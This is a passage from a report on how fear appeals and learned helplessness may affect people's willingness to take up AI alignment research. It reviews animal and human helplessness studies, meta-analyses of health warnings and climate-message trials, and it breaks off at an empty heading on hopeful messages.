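Unlike dogs, presumably, people ask why they failed. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, argued that their answer determines how far helplessness spreads, how long it lasts and whether it damages self-esteem. For example, when a scholar's paper gets a scathing rejection, "I am stupid" implies that future papers will fail too, whereas "the editor is stupid" implies that they may succeed with a different editor.

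They classify the causes people give for failure in three ways. A cause is internal if the person thinks their peers would have succeeded, and external if the person thinks their peers would have failed too. It is also either lasting or temporary, and either general (affecting many kinds of task) or specific to one. The table applies this scheme to a researcher whose alignment project has failed.

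| Cause of the failure | Passing | Lasting |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal and specific** | I rushed this experiment | I am bad at this kind of experiment |
| **Internal and general** | I was exhausted all year | I am not clever enough for research |
| **External and specific** | The model we tested had a fault | This method cannot work for anyone |
| **External and general** | Funding cuts disrupted every project | Nobody can solve alignment |

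"My method failed" is a specific explanation. Even if the method will never work, the researcher can try another one and has no reason to expect the same result. "Nobody can solve this" covers every method, including those the researcher has not tried, so the theory predicts that they will give up on alignment altogether. They should still work normally on something else, because the explanation doesn't apply to other fields. They should also keep their self-esteem, since they think everyone else would have failed too. A researcher who concludes "I am not clever enough" should lose both motivation and self-esteem, and may also do worse outside alignment.

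Abramson and colleagues call helplessness personal when someone thinks that others could succeed where they cannot, and universal when someone thinks that nobody could. Their example of universal helplessness is a father who does everything he can for a child with leukaemia, an illness they describe as incurable, and finally gives up. These categories correspond closely to the efficacy beliefs in the fear appeal theories. Personal helplessness combines low self-efficacy with high response efficacy, and universal helplessness is low response efficacy. Carla, the student who was sure that she could do alignment research and sure that it would not help, has the belief behind universal helplessness, though she has not yet failed at anything.

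The early evidence for the role of explanations was mixed. Abramson and colleagues describe an experiment in which students failed a task and then went to what they thought was an unrelated study. Those who had been told the task predicted college grades did worse in the second study than those told it was just an experiment in learning. In another experiment, students failed at unsolvable problems labelled as either increasingly easy or increasingly hard. The "easy" label led to worse performance on later anagrams, and the "hard" label to better performance. If this carries over to research, failing at a problem with a reputation for being very hard may do little damage, provided the person thinks it is hard but not impossible.

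However, two other experiments found no harm from either personal or universal explanations. Their results are hard to interpret because the students who received the standard helplessness treatment showed no harm either. Most of the earlier studies had not measured explanations, so Abramson and colleagues had to infer them from the results.

It is also unclear whether blaming a failure on the problem's difficulty helps. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* reports that depressed students did much better on a later task when they attributed their failure to the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. According to Abramson and colleagues, students who were not depressed did poorly on that task with either explanation. Telling researchers "nobody could have done this" might therefore help only those who are already low.

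In 1989 Abramson, Gerald Metalsky and Lauren Alloy developed these ideas into the hopelessness theory of depression. According to *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (Meier, Meine and colleagues, 2025), its central claim is that people become depressed when they expect bad outcomes and think nothing they do will change them. This is more likely if they attribute bad events to lasting and general causes, expect further harm to follow, or infer that something is wrong with themselves. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone and that no research can prevent it has both expectations. But the theory concerns depression, which may not determine whether someone leaves a job.

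### The theory reversed

Almost fifty years after the dog experiments, two of the original researchers, Maier and Seligman, wrote in *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016) that the original theory "got it backward". On their new account, passivity is the automatic, unlearned reaction to prolonged harm, and animals can learn that they have control.

The evidence comes mainly from rats. In the experiments that Baratta and colleagues describe, one rat can stop shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while a partner receives identical shocks but its wheel does nothing. Shock excites a small cluster of cells in the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus. These cells release serotonin into brain areas that govern fear and escape, making the animal more fearful and less inclined to flee. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects this and quiets the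 brainstem cells.

Researchers tested this account by silencing or activating the prefrontal cortex. When they silenced it in rats that had control, the rats still learned to turn the wheel as fast as usual, but later failed to escape shock, just like rats that had never had control. When they activated it in rats without control, those rats later escaped well. Whether a rat became passive therefore depended on whether the brain circuit that normally responds to control was active, rather than on control itself.

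The new account also explains why the effect fades so quickly. Inescapable shock leaves the brainstem cells oversensitive for only a few days. Protection lasts much longer, and adolescent rats that had learned to stop shocks were still protected 56 days later, as adults. Control over shock also protected rats against the effects of defeat by another rat in a different room a week later. But activating the prefrontal region without shock did not protect rats against later shocks.

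This suggests that an early success will help a newcomer most if it comes during some difficulty and they can see that their own action made the difference. A tutorial in which every exercise works at the first attempt would not provide the difficulty. Reproducing a published experiment might meet both conditions if it failed for two weeks until the newcomer found the bug. If a mentor quietly fixed the code instead, the experiment would work but the newcomer might not get the benefit.

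This advice warrants caution because Baratta and colleagues call their extension to people speculative. They also report that control did not protect female rats. Females learned to turn the wheel as well as males, but they relied on a brain system for habits instead of the one that tracks whether an action causes a result. When researchers shifted females to the other system, control protected them too. Nobody yet knows whether anything similar happens in people.

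### Later tests in people

Human studies have been less consistent than the animal work. Song and Vilares (2021), in *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia*, note that uncontrollable events impair people's performance on some tasks but not others, and that in some studies the impairment does not carry over to a new situation. Abramson and colleagues already knew of several studies in which people did better after uncontrollable events. They suggested that people may try to reassert control after leaving the situation in which they felt helpless, or may try harder before concluding that they are helpless.

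Meier and colleagues ran a recent version of the three-group experiment with 168 healthy adults aged 19 to 30. Participants received mild electric shocks and bursts of noise. Some could end them by learning which key to press for each of three shapes, while others received stimulation of matched length that they could not stop. People without control reported feeling more helpless than people with control, but their depression and anxiety did not rise significantly more. Their scores on a broader measure of negative feelings did rise more, but only among women. The shocks and noise lasted about seven minutes in total, which may be too short for a lack of control to make healthy volunteers depressed.

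People's sense of control often differed from the control they had. Of the 80 people with no control, 38 reported a moderate or rising sense of it, while eight of the 50 who had control reported a persistently low sense of it. Those who felt little control became more helpless and more depressed, even after Meier and colleagues allowed for which group they were in. This does not prove that the feeling caused the mood, because the eight who had control but didn't feel it had also pressed the right key much less often and so had stopped fewer of the shocks.

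Meier and colleagues also tried to protect some participants beforehand by raising their self-efficacy. They told these participants, falsely, that they were in the top 10% at coping with bad events, and asked them to recall three difficult situations they had handled well. The participants' self-efficacy ratings rose no more than those of the comparison groups, and they coped no better. This fits an older finding by Teasdale, reported by Abramson and colleagues, that remembering past successes changed how people explained a failure, but only a real success improved their performance. Giving a discouraged researcher a problem they can solve may be more useful than telling them how talented they are.

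### Helplessness and fear control

Helplessness and fear control both involve a belief that action will not work, and both can leave a person doing nothing about a danger. Fear control is a response to a message and can occur in someone who has never tried to reduce the danger. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* describes helplessness as following repeated failed attempts to cope.

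Fear control and helplessness should also look different. A person controlling fear tries to keep the threat out of mind, by avoiding articles about it or deciding that the experts exaggerate. A helpless person has no need to do this, and may read about AI risk every day and agree with the most alarming estimates, yet never start another experiment. If a survey measured only whether people accept the danger, helpless people would look like some of the most committed members of the field.

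The two theories also differ on what happens when the danger seems greater. In Witte's model, a larger threat makes people with low efficacy avoid the subject more. Abramson and colleagues link the loss of motivation to how certain a person is that their actions have no effect, and link the importance of the event only to sadness and loss of self-esteem. So a terrifying lecture should make a student who is controlling fear avoid the subject more, but should barely change how hard a helpless researcher tries.

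Witte's remedy for the fearful student would be a message about solutions that leaves out the threat, but the helplessness experiments suggest that a message is a weak remedy and that people need to succeed at something. Abramson and colleagues describe a study in which students who had been through inescapable noise escaped noise normally after solving either four or twelve problems.

### Does it fit alignment work?

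Learned helplessness does not fit a newcomer who has only read pessimistic essays. This person has not yet tried to do alignment research, so they have had no uncontrollable experience with it. In one control procedure from the human experiments, researchers played inescapable noise to people but told them just to listen and not try to stop it. According to Abramson and colleagues, these people did not become helpless. Someone who reads about a danger without trying to reduce it is more like these listeners than like the students who pressed a useless button.

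The laboratory evidence for helplessness comes from people who had tried and failed. A defender of the 1978 theory could object that only the expectation of failure matters, however a person acquires it, and that an essay arguing that alignment is nearly impossible might create it. That is possible, but if reading is enough, helplessness becomes another name for low response efficacy and adds little to what Rogers had already said. The 2016 revision fits newcomers even less well, because it traces passivity to prolonged harm, and reading an essay is mild and brief by comparison.

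Working researchers are better candidates for learned helplessness, but they have far fewer chances than the dogs did to learn that nothing works. The dogs in the main 1967 experiments received 64 shocks in about an hour and a half. A researcher might finish two projects a year, although each contains many smaller setbacks.

How much control alignment researchers have depends on which outcome they watch. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 researchers together raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by ten percentage points and that each contributes equally. Each then raises it by 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000. Nobody could detect an effect that small from experience, especially on an event that happens at most once. Researchers who judge their work only by whether it is saving the world will see no sign that they have any control, even if the field is succeeding.

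Partial results are much easier to see. A researcher can plant a dangerous behaviour in a test model and check whether a new method finds it. If the method finds it in 60% of models and the old one in 20%, a few dozen trials will show the difference. The researcher has real control over this result, and on the 2016 account that could protect them against later failures. This works less well for someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky largely does, that success on today's models is no guide to more powerful ones. Such a researcher may succeed often without seeing any of it as progress on the problem that worries them.

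Researchers can also leave, which the dogs in the hammock could not. Someone who resigns after three failed projects and finds a job in another field has acted effectively to end an unpleasant situation, which looks more like jumping the barrier than lying still. Helplessness would better describe someone who stays in the post but stops proposing experiments, or who has a promising result and doesn't follow it up. Counting departures from the field would miss these people and include many who are not helpless.

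A stricter test could borrow the 1967 design. New research fellows would start with a solvable problem, an unsolvable one that looked similar, or no problem, and then everyone would get the same new problem. If those who started with the unsolvable problem gave up sooner than the others, that would be evidence of helplessness in the population this report is about. The experimenters would have to tell them the truth afterwards, and could then test whether learning that nobody could have solved the problem is enough to get them working again.

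## Experiments on health warnings, with and without efficacy messages

In the experiments closest to the situation of a newcomer who has only heard about AI risk, people read or hear a warning and then decide what to do about it. Psychologists have made hundreds of comparisons in such experiments, mostly on health, but still disagree about warnings that offer no effective response. Some think these warnings help a little, while others think they do nothing or make people defensive.

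Suppose experimenters want to know how to recruit students to an alignment fellowship. They write a mild and a severe account of the danger, and an encouraging and a discouraging account of the research. Each student reads one of the four combinations, picked at random. Psychologists call this a full factorial design, and it lets them measure two things:

- **Threat effect:** how much more willing students are to apply after the severe account than after the mild one.
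- **Efficacy effect:** how much more willing they are after the encouraging account than after the discouraging one.

Rogers's 1983 theory and Witte's model both predict a larger threat effect among students who read the encouraging account. A recruiter with bad news needs to know whether the effect is positive or negative among those who read the discouraging one.

### Four meta-analyses

Few experimenters have used all four groups. Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, in which researchers average the results of many experiments, giving larger ones more weight. The average depends heavily on which experiments they include.

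Witte and Mike Allen combined more than 100 articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). A shortened French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), reports that stronger warnings had small positive effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (correlations of 0.11 to 0.15, or a *d* of about 0.2 to 0.3). Allen and Witte also sorted messages by whether threat and efficacy were high or low. As expected, messages with high threat and high efficacy persuaded people most. Messages with high threat and low efficacy came next, ahead of both kinds of low-threat message, which Allen and Witte had not expected. They suggest that people may pay more attention to any message about a serious threat. But they still advise health campaigners that strong warnings work only alongside equally strong efficacy messages, which is a stronger claim than their results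 support.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were much stricter about which studies they included, accepting only full factorial experiments that measured behaviour. They found six. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only after pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

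Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, included any experiment that compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, or with no message, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. They found 248 separate samples, with 27,372 people in total. The average effect of the more frightening message was 0.29. It was 0.43 for warnings with an efficacy message and 0.21 for warnings without one. They concluded that there were "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

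Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, asked which part of an efficacy message matters. They excluded studies that measured only attitudes or described their messages too briefly to show what the messages said about efficacy. In the remaining 158 comparisons, covering 19,736 people, the average threat effect was 0.31. The effect was larger when the message said the recommended action works, but telling people they could carry it out made no detectable difference.

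| Meta-analysis | Evidence admitted | Outcomes | Threat effect with efficacy information | Threat effect without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Over 100 articles | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour, rejection of the message | Positive | Positive |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 full factorial experiments | Behaviour | 0.31 | None detected |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | 0.43 | 0.21 |
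| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | Intentions, behaviour | 0.35 (response efficacy) | 0.18 |

The last two columns show only what a stronger threat adds. Researchers largely agree on the effect of efficacy information. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 comparisons in which everyone read a strong warning and only some also read encouraging efficacy information. The encouraged groups scored 0.79 higher, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found for behaviour. Encouragement therefore seems to do considerably more than extra fear for an audience that is already frightened. In the earlier example, 5% of students who read a plain warning apply for a fellowship, and a shift of 0.79 would raise that share to about 20%. That is probably optimistic for a career decision, because these experiments mostly concerned much easier actions.

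### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Peters and colleagues detected no effect of threat without high efficacy, while Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.21. The difference may be partly because Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour. People can easily say they intend to act a minute after a frightening message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles up to 2024, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured vaccination itself. In that study, a flipchart about tetanus led to the same number of vaccinations with or without a fear appeal.

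Road safety campaigns show a similar gap between fear and action. In *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013) found a large correlation (0.64) between drivers receiving a threatening message and feeling afraid. But in the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, driving-safety warnings had an average effect of only 0.11, small enough to be due to chance.

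But the choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation. When Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at behaviour alone, warnings that stressed both severity and susceptibility still had a clear positive effect, between 0.24 and 0.63.

A second difference is that Peters and colleagues compared people randomly assigned to high or low efficacy within the same experiment. Tannenbaum and colleagues mostly compared experiments whose messages mentioned efficacy with experiments whose messages did not. These two sets of experiments may differ in other ways. For example, campaigners may be more likely to write "this is easy and it works" about actions that are easy and effective. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between studies are correlational. Peters and colleagues' method avoids this problem, but six experiments may be too few to distinguish an effect of 0.2 from zero.

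The third difference is what counts as low efficacy. People can already believe they are able to protect themselves even when a warning doesn't include an efficacy message. Most people who read a warning about skin cancer, for example, already know about sunscreen and have no trouble using it. Many of the 154 samples without an efficacy message may therefore have included people with high perceived efficacy. If so, the 0.21 overstates the effect of a warning on people who believe they can do nothing about the threat.

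Gerjo Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues used these points to argue against fear appeals in general in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018). They argued that a sound experiment must compare threatening with non-threatening messages at both high and low efficacy, assign people at random and measure behaviour. By that standard, they said, the evidence does not support positive effects, and frightening people changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, they were unconvinced even by positive results from frightening pictures on cigarette packets, because those studies had not taken smokers' self-efficacy into account.

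Moussaoui and colleagues list seven published replies. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* reports that critics accused Kok and colleagues of taking a one-sided view of the literature. In *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, one of the critics, Malouff, agreed that behaviour is the most important outcome but disagreed about how researchers can show causation and how much self-efficacy smokers have.

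The disagreement about smokers affects which experiments are useful. If most smokers already believe they could quit, researchers can learn whether a warning helps them by giving it to a random half of them, without varying efficacy. But researchers do need to vary efficacy to test Witte's theory or to predict how a less hopeful audience will respond. Kok and colleagues are therefore right about what a test of the theory requires, but their standard is too strict for judging whether a particular campaign helped.

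In the strict evidence, Peters and colleagues found that threat had no effect when efficacy was low, not that it backfired. Their results imply that a frightening talk that offered no hope would waste the recruiter's time but not drive away students who would otherwise have applied.

### Individual experiments

Averages can hide a lot of variation, but Tannenbaum and colleagues also list the results of individual experiments, including several that measured the threat effect separately at low and high efficacy. Self and Rogers (1990) and Smalec and Klingle (2000) are among the theory's clearest successes. Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues (2004), Wong and Cappella (2009) and Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) also found a larger threat effect at high efficacy. Wurtele and Maddux (1987) found a very different pattern. A minus sign in the table means that people who got the stronger warning moved away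 from the advice.

| Experiment | Outcome | People in each comparison | Threat effect, low or no efficacy | Threat effect, high efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self and Rogers | Intentions | 42 | −0.55 | 0.64 |
| Smalec and Klingle | Behaviour | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues | Attitudes and intentions | 55 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Wong and Cappella | Intentions | About 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
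| Smerecnik and Ruiter | Intentions | 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Wurtele and Maddux | Intentions | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

Smalec and Klingle tried to persuade people with bulimia to seek help. The high-efficacy message said that this would be easy because they only had to talk to someone who was there to help. The low-efficacy message said that admitting the problem to a stranger would probably be difficult. A stronger threat made people more likely to report seeking help after the high-efficacy message and, apparently, less likely after the low-efficacy one.

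The apparent backfires are weak evidence on their own. Assuming equal groups, the margin of error on a comparison of 42 people is about 0.6 either way, so the −0.55 in Self and Rogers's experiment could be chance. The difference between their two results, which is 1.19 with a margin of about 0.9, is harder to dismiss. The same is true of Smalec and Klingle's experiment. Both experiments therefore give better support to the claim that efficacy makes warnings more effective than to the claim that warnings backfire without it.

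Wong and Cappella's experiment is by far the largest of the six and gives the most precise estimate. The threat effect was almost exactly zero at low efficacy (with a margin of error of about 0.24) and 0.81 at high efficacy. This closely matches what Peters and colleagues found for behaviour.

Wurtele and Maddux told women that a lack of exercise put them at risk, and varied the two kinds of efficacy message separately. The response efficacy message said that exercise changes blood fats in a way that prevents heart attacks. The self-efficacy message said that people have a natural urge to be active, so starting would be easy. Stressing the women's risk had its largest effect, 1.42, when there was no efficacy message. The effect was 0.75 with the response efficacy message alone, 1.22 with both, and −0.11 with the self-efficacy message alone.

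This is nearly the opposite of the prediction. The self-efficacy message may have already persuaded the women who read the milder warning, leaving little for the stronger warning to add. Or the women may have already known that exercise is good for them, and so did not need an efficacy message. Either way, a small threat effect doesn't mean that few people will act. For example, if a cheerful account of alignment research already fills every place on a course, adding a frightening one can't increase enrolment.

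Bigsby and Albarracín found no other experiment that varied the two kinds of efficacy independently and measured intentions or behaviour. Their conclusion that self-efficacy information adds nothing detectable therefore rests mainly on comparisons between different studies. Two-thirds of their comparisons contained no such information, and the likely range for its added effect runs from −0.29 to 0.50, so it could be quite useful. It also has more room to matter in alignment, because few people can already do research, whereas most can already use a condom or take a walk. We can learn little from evidence that exercise is easy to start about the classmate from the first section, who believed that alignment research would help but expected never to be hired.

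Some warnings seem to fail even when paired with a strong efficacy message. Witte and Morrison (1995) told people that condoms greatly reduce the risk of HIV and are easy to use consistently, but the more threatening message still had an effect of −0.32, though this could be due to chance.

Variation on this scale also qualifies the claim that fear appeals do not backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that results differed between samples by much more than chance would produce. A rough calculation from their figures gives the true effects a standard deviation of about 0.4. If those effects follow a bell curve centred on 0.29, nearly a quarter of them are below zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues showed that none of the factors they examined reliably identifies those cases. A recruiter can expect a warning to help on average, but should still test it on a few students before giving it to a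 thousand.

### Messages that say the action will fail

Describing a danger without mentioning a remedy is different from saying that the remedy won't work. This matters for alignment because the most pessimistic advocates, such as MIRI in *The Problem*, say it won't work.

Earlier meta-analyses treated the two kinds of message alike. Bigsby and Albarracín separated them and found little research on the second kind. Only 17 of their 158 comparisons, with 1,311 people, used a message that cast doubt on whether the action works. Ten, with 575 people, used one that cast doubt on the audience's ability to carry it out, and eight did both. Bigsby and Albarracín think this is partly because researchers consider it unethical to lower people's confidence that they can protect their own health.

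| What the warning said about efficacy | Comparisons | Average threat effect |
|---|---|---|
| The action works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether the action works | 60 | 0.18 |
| The action may not work | 17 | 0.23 |
| The action is hard to carry out | 10 | 0.09 |

If hopelessness makes warnings backfire, the last two averages should be negative. Neither is, although the 0.09 is too small to distinguish from zero. Bigsby and Albarracín report a margin of error of about 0.05 for the 0.23, but a sample of 1,311 people can't give a margin much below 0.11. Even with the wider margin, the whole range is above zero. When they adjusted for the topic and the other information in the message, they could not tell whether casting doubt on the action was better or worse than saying nothing about it. The likely difference ranged from 0.22 worse to 0.51 better.

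The researchers offer two explanations for why the frightening messages didn't backfire. Experimenters may have put more effort into these messages than into the milder ones, making the frightening ones more persuasive for reasons unrelated to fear. Or any mention of efficacy, even a discouraging one, may prompt people to think about what they could do. The second explanation is plausible for a confident student, who might hear "nobody knows how to solve this" as an invitation to try.

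These results are not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, in a factorial experiment, the people who read the milder warning also read the discouraging information, so the comparison measures the effect of adding fear to bad news, not the harm done by the bad news itself. Second, the 19 comparisons of people who all read a strong warning come closer to measuring that harm, and in those the discouraged or uninformed groups did much worse than the encouraged ones. Bigsby and Albarracín did not report separate figures for people who read bad news and people who read nothing about efficacy.

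The bad news in these experiments was also fairly mild. Smerecnik and Ruiter's discouraging message was "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV", which is true but leaves condoms well worth using. Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues told women that breast self-examination was hard to do and less effective at detecting cancer. Neither message is nearly as bleak as a claim that the recommended action will almost certainly fail and everyone will die. The experiments therefore hardly test whether a message as bleak as *The Problem* makes people less likely to act than hearing nothing, and they give no good evidence that it does.

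### Avoidance and denial

Most of these experimenters measured whether people accepted a warning, and few measured defensive responses such as avoidance, denial and resistance to persuasion. Witte and Allen gathered the available evidence and report that stronger fear appeals had a correlation of 0.20 with defensive responses, slightly higher than their correlation with attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Efficacy information reduced defensive responses, with a correlation of −0.11. Defensive responses were greatest when strong fear was combined with low efficacy.

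This is better evidence for Witte's model than any of the persuasion results. It also fits an earlier experiment on breast cancer warnings. Rippetoe and Rogers (1987) measured avoidance and fatalism directly and found that the more threatening message increased both helpful and defensive responses.

A warning can therefore raise both the average willingness to act and the amount of avoidance. Suppose a bleak lecture makes ten students in a hundred more interested in alignment research and leads five others to avoid the subject. A recruiter who counts applications will see a success. Someone trying to keep the subject open to as many people as possible might object to losing the five, particularly if a different talk would have interested them. But Allen and Witte found only a weak negative correlation (−0.18) between the two kinds of response, so many people who react defensively may also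 take the advice.

Laboratory experiments probably miss some avoidance, because participants usually have to sit through the whole message. Allen and Witte point out that researchers don't know whether television viewers watch a frightening advertisement or change channel. Similarly, a student can close an essay about AI after the first paragraph. However, the review of vaccination messages found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on how people looked for and processed information, which is the opposite of avoidance. But people who fear a disease can look up a vaccine that works, whereas a search for solutions to alignment may be less reassuring.

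### How a career differs from a vaccination

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that warnings were about twice as effective when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (*d* = 0.43), as when they recommended something people must keep doing, such as exercising (*d* = 0.21). A research career takes sustained effort, but the first step towards one may be a single action. Tannenbaum and colleagues count signing up for a stress management course as a single action, and signing up for an introductory alignment course is similar. A speaker may therefore do better to end a talk with "apply for this course by Friday" than with "spend your life on this". The experiments don't show whether people who sign up after a frightening talk are still involved a year later.

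It is less clear how frightening the talk should be. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which experimenters used at least three levels of fear, and compared the highest level with the middle one. The average difference was −0.05, so the extra fear neither helped nor hurt. But individual results ranged from −2.58 to 1.06, and the true average could be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24.

One of these studies, Chu (1966), reported results at different levels of efficacy. High fear changed behaviour more than moderate fear did at high efficacy (0.36), slightly less at medium efficacy (−0.18) and much more at low efficacy (1.06). The first two results fit Witte's model, but the third does not, because the model predicts that extra fear will most put off people with low efficacy, and in Chu's study they responded to it best.

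These comparisons are between different people, and the pattern within one person may differ. Bigsby and Albarracín describe recent studies that measured the same people at different levels of fear and found a curved relationship between fear and persuasion. So Ben, the worried but hopeful student, could respond well to one lecture and badly to a more frightening one.

Warnings about AI often mention death, and 89 of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis involved messages that did too. When experimenters measured the outcome on the same day, the average effect was 0.16 for messages that mentioned death and 0.34 for those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated these as equal because their margins of error overlap. But the difference between them is 0.18, with a margin of about 0.15, which is weak evidence that mentioning death makes a message less effective at first. One to 14 days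 later, messages that mentioned death appeared to do much better, though this is based on only five samples, and after two weeks there was little difference.

The worst average in the analysis, −0.11, was for messages that mentioned death and also asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. Examples include warnings about reckless driving for men who were proud of their driving. This average, based on 18 samples, could easily be due to chance. It still suggests some care with engineers who are proud of building more capable AI systems. Telling them that their work may kill everyone threatens their self-esteem as well as their safety, which gives them a reason to reject the message whatever they think of alignment research.

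University students, who made up more than half of the samples, seemed to respond to warnings more strongly (0.34) than the general population did (0.14), though the difference could be chance. Warnings also worked better in samples with more women, with the effect falling by about 0.03 for every ten-percentage-point drop in the share of women. The average sample was 66% female, so in a machine-learning class that is 20% women, the average effect of 0.29 would fall to about 0.15. The difference by gender may partly reflect the topics of the studies, since warnings about breast cancer go to women and deal with a disease that people already take seriously.

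The topic may be the largest difference between these experiments and alignment. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, the average effect was 0.55 for warnings about cancer but only 0.06 for warnings about the environment and society, the lowest of ten topics. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a higher figure, 0.24, for a similar category. Both estimates come from only about a dozen comparisons, but they are relevant because environmental warnings, like warnings about AI, mostly ask people to act to benefit others.

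## Experiments on warnings about climate change and AI

One person can do little about a danger as large as climate change or AI. A student may be sure that alignment research will succeed and that they could do it, but still doubt that the field needs one more researcher. Experiments on climate messages show how people respond to warnings about a shared danger. A few researchers have also tested warnings about AI, but they have measured people's thoughts and intentions, not their career choices.

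### When one person's effort barely changes the outcome

For a shared danger, response efficacy divides into two beliefs. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can reach its goal by acting together. Participative efficacy is the belief that one's own part adds to the group's success. If P(n) is the chance a student gives to avoiding an AI catastrophe when n people work on alignment, the two beliefs are roughly:

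collective efficacy = P(n) − P(0)

participative efficacy = P(n + 1) − P(n)

In the earlier example, 2,000 researchers together reduce the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points. This collective efficacy is a good reason for society to pay for the research, but each researcher's participative efficacy is only about 0.005 percentage points. It may be even lower for someone applying to a popular fellowship, because a rejected applicant of similar ability would otherwise have taken the place. It may be much higher for someone with a rare skill.

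People with more confidence in their group are more likely to take part in its efforts. *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts* (2013) describes this as a puzzle, because a self-interested person who expects the group to succeed without them should leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. The paper proposes that people also act on participative efficacy, the belief that their own participation will help the group succeed. Three studies supported this explanation, but they were correlational, and joining a campaign may itself lead people to believe that their part matters.

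Psychologists define participative efficacy more loosely than in the equation, as the belief that one makes a difference to the group's efforts. By this definition, new researchers can easily notice their own contribution, for example when they fix code that their team needs to finish an experiment. A recruiter could therefore honestly raise participative efficacy by describing a particular job that nobody is doing, without suggesting that one student will save the world.

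The evidence on collective efficacy is broader and comes mostly from research on protest. The meta-analysis *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results on three possible causes of collective action: a sense of injustice, a belief that the group can put things right, and identification with the group. Each had a medium-sized effect, even after controlling for the other two. Efficacy mattered less for lasting disadvantages built into society than for more limited ones, while identification with the group predicted action against both.

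If this carries over to alignment, making students feel part of the field may matter as much as convincing them that the field can succeed. It may not carry over, because protesters usually belong to a group with a grievance, and most machine-learning students do not think of themselves that way. Research also requires years of commitment, much more than the afternoon it takes to join a march.

Collective efficacy may not motivate people who think the situation is hopeless. Science Trends' *The Role Of Hope In Promoting Participation In Collective Action* describes experiments in which researchers varied how capable a group seemed and whether change seemed possible. Making the group seem more capable increased people's willingness to act only when hope was high. For one experiment, on gun control, the researchers recruited 249 liberal Americans soon after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas.

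The distinction is useful for someone like Carla, who thinks that no group can solve the problem. Telling her that the field has brilliant people and plenty of money would raise her opinion of the group, but she would need a reason to think that the problem has a solution.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the climate trials, which compared 11 short exercises and messages in 59,440 people from 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, with plenty of threat and little hope. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

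The researchers then measured four outcomes. They asked how strongly people believed in climate change, whether they supported policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. To measure the fourth, they let participants search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

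The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention in the trial. But people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change, even though it made many of them more willing to share.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest learned helplessness as one possible reason for the drop in tree planting, because a vivid account of the danger might make planting a few trees seem pointless. This would be a loss of participative efficacy rather than helplessness in the original sense, since the participants had not already tried and failed to stop climate change. The trial did not test whether participants thought planting trees was pointless.

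Participants may instead have run out of patience. Three other exercises appeared to reduce tree planting: making climate change feel closer, appealing to people to work together, and writing a letter for a child to read in the future. The exercises that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, and two of them, the letter and the appeal to work together, do not sound especially hopeless. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five of the others increased tree planting, although some of the negative effects remained.

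The task was also better at detecting harm than benefit. About half of the participants completed all eight pages, the maximum, so the task could not have shown whether a message made them more motivated.

Sharing a fact takes one click, so the sharing result is weak evidence about demanding work. A bleak lecture on AI could spread widely online and still bring in few researchers. The tree-planting result is more relevant, but the task, searching for digits, was deliberately dull, and a student may find alignment research fascinating. The reward also differs, because each page reliably resulted in a planted tree, while a year of research may produce nothing.

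The researchers also asked academics and members of the public to predict the results for Americans. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as "nothing will work". Recruiters who feel certain that one kind of talk inspires people and another drives them away may be no better at predicting how people will respond.

### Hopeful messages

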